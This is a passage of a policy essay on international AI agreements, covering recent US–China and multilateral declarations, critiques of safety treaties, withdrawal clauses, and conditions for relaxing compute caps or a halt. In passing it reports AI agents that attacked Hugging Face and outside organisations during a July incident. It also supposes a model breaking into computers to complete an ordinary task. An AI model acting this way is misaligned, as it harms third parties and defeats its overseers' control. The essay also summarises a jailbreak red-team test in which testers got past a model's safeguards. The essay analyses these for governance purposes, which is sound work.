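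American officials also describe the benefits of leading in AI in the terms that make restraint hardest. Sinha quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Sinha points out that this view corresponds to setting the winner's advantage at its maximum in the Leuven model.

Trump and Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed on two small steps in Washington in late September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the fact sheet doesn't define which incidents count, what each side must tell the other, or when the channel will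 start. China's foreign ministry added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

Trump made clear that none of this would slow American companies. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress. He put the American lead at a year or more, perhaps two, well above Epoch AI's average of seven months. In the Leuven model, a leader loses least by pausing when its lead is long, but Trump treats the lead as a reason to share nothing.

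The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This would extend the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons to other military decisions. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a broader and vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

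Chinese officials have been more willing than American ones to endorse controls in general terms, but they have accepted no limit on development. Lee thinks China's leaders have their own reason to go further, because they care about social stability as much as about catching up with the United States, and an AI system that hacked state institutions or spread disorder would threaten that stability. China's new AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which treats AI safety as a national risk, supports this reading. The *Triple Risk* paper adds that so far only Washington appears to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence. But Alibaba's announcement shows that Chinese companies want to build superintelligence too.

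### What other governments have signed

Other governments have signed several declarations since September 2026, none of them binding. The table sorts these and the American and Chinese steps by the goal they mainly serve.

| Statement | Who is behind it | Goal it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | United States and China | None yet, though it could support a conditional treaty |
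| Understanding on military decisions (November 2026) | United States and China | Red line on a use |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | 22 leaders at its launch | Safety standards, with one element of a conditional treaty |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Nine governments and nine companies | Safety standards |
| Manchester Compact (planned for November 2027) | Britain, for the G20 | Safety standards |
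| Framework for managing AI risk (proposed November 2026) | The UN Secretary-General | Safety standards |
| Bridgetown Call to Action (November 2026) | A summit in Barbados | Access to AI for poorer countries |

No government on this list has asked for a halt or for non-proliferation. The United States, which does the most to prevent proliferation, uses its own chip controls. Most of the statements ask for measures much like those in the White House Accord, plus incident reporting.

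Stubb and Støre deliberately didn't ask for a slowdown or a pause in their Call for Control, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Stubb hopes that the United States and China will join. He would personally like a UN agency similar to the IAEA, but he left the institution's form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN. The Call goes beyond ordinary standards only where it asks countries to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). A conditional treaty would need such meetings, but the Call doesn't name the thresholds or say what the states would do when they met.

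The Paris Call has gained signatories since its launch. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments on 9 November. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Britain's signature is a change from its position in February 2025. The United States did not join, though Stanciuc reports that Bessent took part in the discussions by video.

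Its strongest clause commits developers to building mechanisms that can shut down a model within their control, "including during training and internal use", which would cover a model like the unreleased one behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. The promise on testing is weaker, since developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories acknowledge the danger of people removing the safeguards from open-weight models but set no limit on publishing weights. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that nobody has explained how the declaration will be enforced.

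Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the group in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so this is the only planned statement in the table that would need the consent of both, along with many other countries. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check them, and AI must serve the public good.

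Burnham says the world is near a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction, but none of the four principles limits how fast companies may let that happen. The UK AI Security Institute wrote to him that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait until the November 2027 summit to act. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before this year's G20 meeting in Miami.

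On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested starting with shared safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). In September he had also asked for "responsible pacing", which made him one of the few senior officials to endorse a slower pace.

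Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the statement from the Barbados summit where Guterres spoke urged governments and companies to invest in AI in the Global South, and that participants proposed regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Such help would be the counterpart of the NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear technology. A treaty that offered only restrictions would probably attract few of the countries that will never build a frontier model. Even governments that favour controls may not want to slow their own AI development. Lee wants an international AI organisation with agreed red lines, but in the same article advises South Korea to "press the accelerator".

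### The case against safety treaties

Some critics think that a treaty would do harm even if governments signed it. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that AI helps the United States defend its networks, run its armed forces and improve its health care, and that limits would give these advantages to China. They think that states cheat when their security is at risk and that agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", so the United States would obey while its rivals caught up. They object to binding limits, but still think it wise for countries to talk about AI safety.

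The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. That treaty had no inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which did allow inspections. When Russia later deployed a forbidden missile, the United States detected it and eventually left the treaty. So authoritarian governments do sometimes keep agreements, and these cases suggest that inspections matter more than the type of government.

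McBride and Thierer answer that inspections would be much harder with AI, because monitors would need deep access to models, data and code. They think governments and companies are very unlikely to grant it. This objection is fair for the rules that are hardest to check, such as a ban on research, but weaker for rules on chips or published weights.

They also ask who would decide what "safe" or "aligned" means, since people disagree even within one country. They fear a treaty could weaken free speech protections in the United States. A broad treaty on AI and human values would run into both problems, but an agreement limited to catastrophes, as Wagman proposes, would largely avoid them.

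Part of the article is now out of date. McBride and Thierer cited research suggesting that AI was unlikely to create new threats from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and treated warnings of catastrophe mainly as the work of interest groups. They wrote in January 2025, before models began attacking real organisations during tests. Their point about harm to innovation still holds, and they note that AI companies have withheld models from European customers because of EU rules. But testing rules would do far less harm than a halt would.

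Others say that treaties are unnecessary because existing law already punishes careless companies. David Sacks argues that leading companies can slow down without anyone's permission and that the threat of lawsuits already gives them a reason to prevent misbehaviour. Two company heads say that customers will also abandon AI agents that misbehave. Sinha replies that the agents in the July incident attacked outsiders, and customers who were not harmed have little reason to leave. He thinks liability is the right tool for such harm, but it applies only after the harm is done, and nobody can insure against a catastrophe. A lawsuit also needs a court with jurisdiction over the developer, and an American hospital would struggle to find one if it were harmed by a model from a company in Hangzhou.

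## When should the limits be relaxed or ended?

A government that doubts a treaty may still sign it if it can see how the limits would end. When it signs, it can't know how dangerous the next AI models will be, how much growth it is giving up or whether its rivals will cheat. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, explains that more states ratify a treaty they can lawfully leave, and that they may also promise more in it. But if leaving is easy, a state may withdraw as soon as its duties become inconvenient, and the others, expecting this, put less effort into meeting theirs.

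Omitting an exit clause does not prevent states from leaving. Indonesia left the UN in 1965, and Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia left UNESCO in the 1950s, although neither organisation's founding treaty provided for withdrawal. All four returned within a few years.

Long notice periods may even attract members, since they protect each state from a sudden departure by the others. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) studied 619 environmental treaties and found that states were more likely to sign those with longer notice periods, though few treaties had them. States also preferred exit clauses similar to those in treaties they had already signed.

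Some governments will worry about the opposite, that a temporary limit becomes permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered its oldest nuclear reactors shut for three months, and none of them restarted.

### How earlier treaties ended

None of the eight cases Finke reviewed has a clause that would end it once it succeeded, so the table lists how long each was meant to last and how a member could leave. The two ozone treaties count as one case.

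| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| NPT (1968) | 25 years; members made it permanent in 1995 | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
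| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | No member has left |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol (1985, 1987) | Unlimited | One year, after the first four years | No member has left |
| START (1991) | 15 years, extendable by five | Six months | It expired in 2009; its successor, New START, expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
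| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | One year, and never during a war | No member has left |

Japan gave the required two years' notice because it wanted a larger navy than the Washington treaty allowed. Within a year of the treaty's end, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's size limit. The notice period gave the other powers time to prepare but did not prevent a naval race.

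The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush withdrew from it because he thought it stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states, a reason that had little to do with Russia. The treaty allowed a party to leave if "extraordinary events" had endangered its "supreme interests". As Helfer notes, arms control treaties usually let the departing state judge for itself whether that has happened. If an AI treaty had the same clause, a government could cite almost any advance by a rival as grounds for leaving.

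North Korea exploited the notice period for leaving the NPT. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only the one remaining day of notice applied. The United States and many other members never accepted the withdrawal as valid, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. An AI treaty could close this loophole by requiring a state that cancels its notice to give the full notice again if it later decides to leave.

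Iran may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) too. Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025, while it was a member. Newsmax's *Iranian Lawmakers Review Possibility of Leaving NPT* (2026) quotes its foreign ministry spokesman asking what a country gains from a treaty whose stronger members deny it its rights and attack its facilities. In September lawmakers were pushing to speed up a withdrawal bill (John, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2026), and in November the state broadcaster was still reporting calls to leave (PressTV, *Iran's NPT exit debate*, 2026). MIRI's draft allows strikes on data centres as a last resort, which would risk driving out the states it most needs to keep.

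### Four tests and seven conditions

Finke considers a cap on training compute that the NATO countries and China have signed, and that members would raise in steps. A relaxation condition is whatever must be true before they take a step. He proposes four tests for such a condition:

- Accuracy: it is met only when the danger has really fallen. Companies with money at stake will try to satisfy its wording, and other groups may try to keep the limits after they have stopped being useful.
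- Verifiability: members can agree on whether it has been met, using evidence they all trust.
- Sovereignty: a member that changes its mind about the risks still has a plausible way out.
- Precedent: earlier treaties have used something like it successfully.

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments are badly frightened of AI but also expect large economic gains from it. Less frightened governments would give accuracy less weight. The table gives his grades for seven kinds of condition.

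| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
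| Members specify the condition later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

A treaty that doesn't say when its limits can be relaxed could still end, because international law lets the parties terminate any treaty if they all agree. A fixed expiry date is simple, but companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the last year buying chips and planning large training runs for the day after.

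The medium accuracy grade for an incident-free period seems generous. If nobody trains a stronger model, a few years without incidents are weak evidence of what one would do. The condition might also be impossible to meet, since one database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. If the condition is instead a global project that must include a particular state, that state can keep the limits in place by staying out.

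Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, so it comes closest to what negotiators care about. To judge it, members could ask a council of experts whether unrestricted development would make human extinction more likely over the next 25 years. A government more worried about unemployment, or less cautious than the experts, might refuse to accept the answer. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove mathematically that a system won't produce certain outputs, or can fully explain its outputs from the concepts it uses internally. Such results would be easier to recognise, but each would cover only part of the danger.

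### Five years, and four months' notice

Nobody can yet write good conditions for relaxing the agreement, so Finke recommends that it last five years while a new organisation drafts them. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the members would have to approve them. If the members couldn't agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

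The idea of settling the details later comes from the ozone treaties, but here the limits would apply from the start and only the terms for loosening them would be settled later. The US government took a similar approach to virus research. In 2014 it stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it resumed in 2017 once officials had written a procedure for reviewing them.

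The plan favours members who want the limits to end. Extending the agreement takes consent, so a government could end the limits by rejecting every draft of the conditions and then opposing an extension. If the limits instead stayed until members agreed to lift them, one cautious government could keep them indefinitely, and fewer states would sign. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could approve the conditions if unanimity looked unlikely, which would help with either problem but give that group more power.

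Five years is also a long time for a fixed cap on compute, because algorithms keep improving. At Epoch AI's rate of sixfold a year, they would become about 7,800 times more efficient, and a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of nearly 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. Progress would probably be slower under a cap, but unless members kept lowering the cap, it would lose much of its effect before they voted on relaxing it.

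Finke bases the four months' notice for withdrawal on how quickly a data centre can be built. He imagines a country outside the agreement, once far behind, that has bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. He assumes that the cap equals roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. According to the Epoch AI data he uses, the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, but the fastest anyone has finished a frontier data centre is about four. A member that gave notice on the day construction began would therefore be free of the cap by the time the outsider could start training. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

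This works only if members notice the construction at once, since a two-month delay would give the outsider a two-month head start. Under a cap as low as MIRI's, the outsider might not need to build anything, because 10,000 H100 chips in an existing data centre would be enough.

Four months also looks short for the members who stay. If the departing state wants to race, its notice is all the warning they get. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods, and MIRI's draft requires 12 months. Peacock and colleagues' finding suggests that a longer period need not put states off, although leaving an environmental treaty is rarely as urgent as leaving an agreement meant to prevent an arms race.

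Physical obstacles could make the length of notice required for withdrawal matter less. The essay *AI breakout time* proposes controls for an AI pause similar to those in the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chip clusters, and chips that would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Under either arrangement, a state that left would have to rebuild much of its computing power before it could resume the restricted work.

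### Conditions for lifting MIRI's halt

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted has no end date and sets no conditions for relaxing its limits. Members would hold a review conference every three years, but only the Executive Council could loosen the central limits, and either the United States or China could prolong the halt for everyone by blocking any change there.

In their commentary, the researchers suggest conditions that might justify lifting the halt. Alignment research would need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that its methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems. Further development would then take place in one cautious project under global monitoring. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment, concentration of power or relations between states.

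Expert agreement would be the hardest of these to obtain. During a halt, researchers could test their methods only on models that already exist or that stay below the cap. Years of success with those models would not prove that the methods work on much more capable ones. The monitored project could gather better evidence by raising capability in small steps, but someone would have to allow the first step before that evidence existed.

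Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last much longer, since leaders could always shorten it. They doubt that AI systems could finish the safety research sooner, because early systems may not be good enough at it and people may not be able to trust the results. They also admit that the halt could end badly if leaders suspected that a secret project was close to superintelligence and decided that ending the agreement and building it themselves was the smaller risk.

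According to Finke, Aguirre believes that nobody should ever develop AI above certain levels of capability. The statement from the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads, is less absolute, but it contains no promise to lift the prohibition once scientists agree and the public approves. Governments hoping to benefit from superintelligence would want that promise.

One advantage of a permanent ban is that it has no relaxation condition to cheat on. Such a ban would be easier to defend for a narrow class of systems than for everything above a compute cap. Compute is a stand-in for danger, so a cap on it eventually needs adjusting, while a ban on systems that can copy themselves and spread without human help would target the danger directly. Finke thinks bans of this kind might need no relaxation condition, but a determined company could fool any existing test for these abilities.

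### Meeting a condition without removing the danger

Members could agree to raise the cap once a highly capable model had withstood 3,000 hours of attack by paid experts. The figure comes from an Anthropic test that Finke uses as a template. In about 3,000 hours, none of the testers found a way to make a protected system answer all ten harmful questions, though many got answers to some. When Anthropic opened a challenge to the public, several people got past every question within five days.

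A company could meet this condition while its model remained dangerous. Someone who wants to make a weapon may need only one of the ten answers. Three thousand hours is also short compared with real use. If a million people each used the model for ten minutes a day, and one in a thousand of them was trying to break its safeguards, those attempts would take up about 167 hours a day and reach the test's total in 18 days. The company could also choose inexperienced testers, or train its filters on questions similar to those it expected in the test.

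Negotiators could fix some of this by having independent officials choose the testers, keep the questions secret, count a single harmful answer as a failure, and repeat the test after each change to the model. But the result would still apply only to the model with its protections in place. Filters on a company's servers do nothing once a thief has copied the weights, and the company may turn them off for its own researchers.

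The test would also not detect loss of control at all. It measures whether people can make a model misbehave, but nobody was trying to make OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. A model could refuse every harmful request for 3,000 hours and still break into other computers to finish an ordinary task. If it was also more capable than its predecessors, the overall risk might have risen when the members raised the cap. Finke does not present any such condition as sufficient by itself.

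### Ending other kinds of agreement

Lifting a halt all at once could cause the same kind of sudden jump in capability as the collapse of a slowdown. Raising the cap in steps would reduce the jump. Tenfold steps from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, for example, would give inspectors two intermediate stages at which to study the new models and, if necessary, lower the cap again.

Ending a non-proliferation agreement would be hard to reverse once companies had published their models' weights, so members could lift the restrictions one AI capability at a time. A ban on publishing models that can attack water companies might end once nearly all of those companies had replaced the vulnerable software. Restrictions on chips could end country by country, as under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. The permitted developers would have little reason to support quick changes, since each relaxation would bring them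 new competitors.

A safety standard needs no end date, because it stops restricting each model that passes. Some companies have adopted similar rules. Meta, for example, has promised to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of risk until it can reduce the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Meta with a detailed procedure for pausing development, but notes that Meta has none for withdrawing a model already in use.

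Governments could keep safety standards for as long as people build AI, as they do for aircraft. Officials are more likely to weaken a standard than to end it, for instance by lowering a pass mark or exempting a type of model. Few people outside the industry would notice such changes, so an agreement could require the standards body to publish and explain each one and let members object before it took effect.
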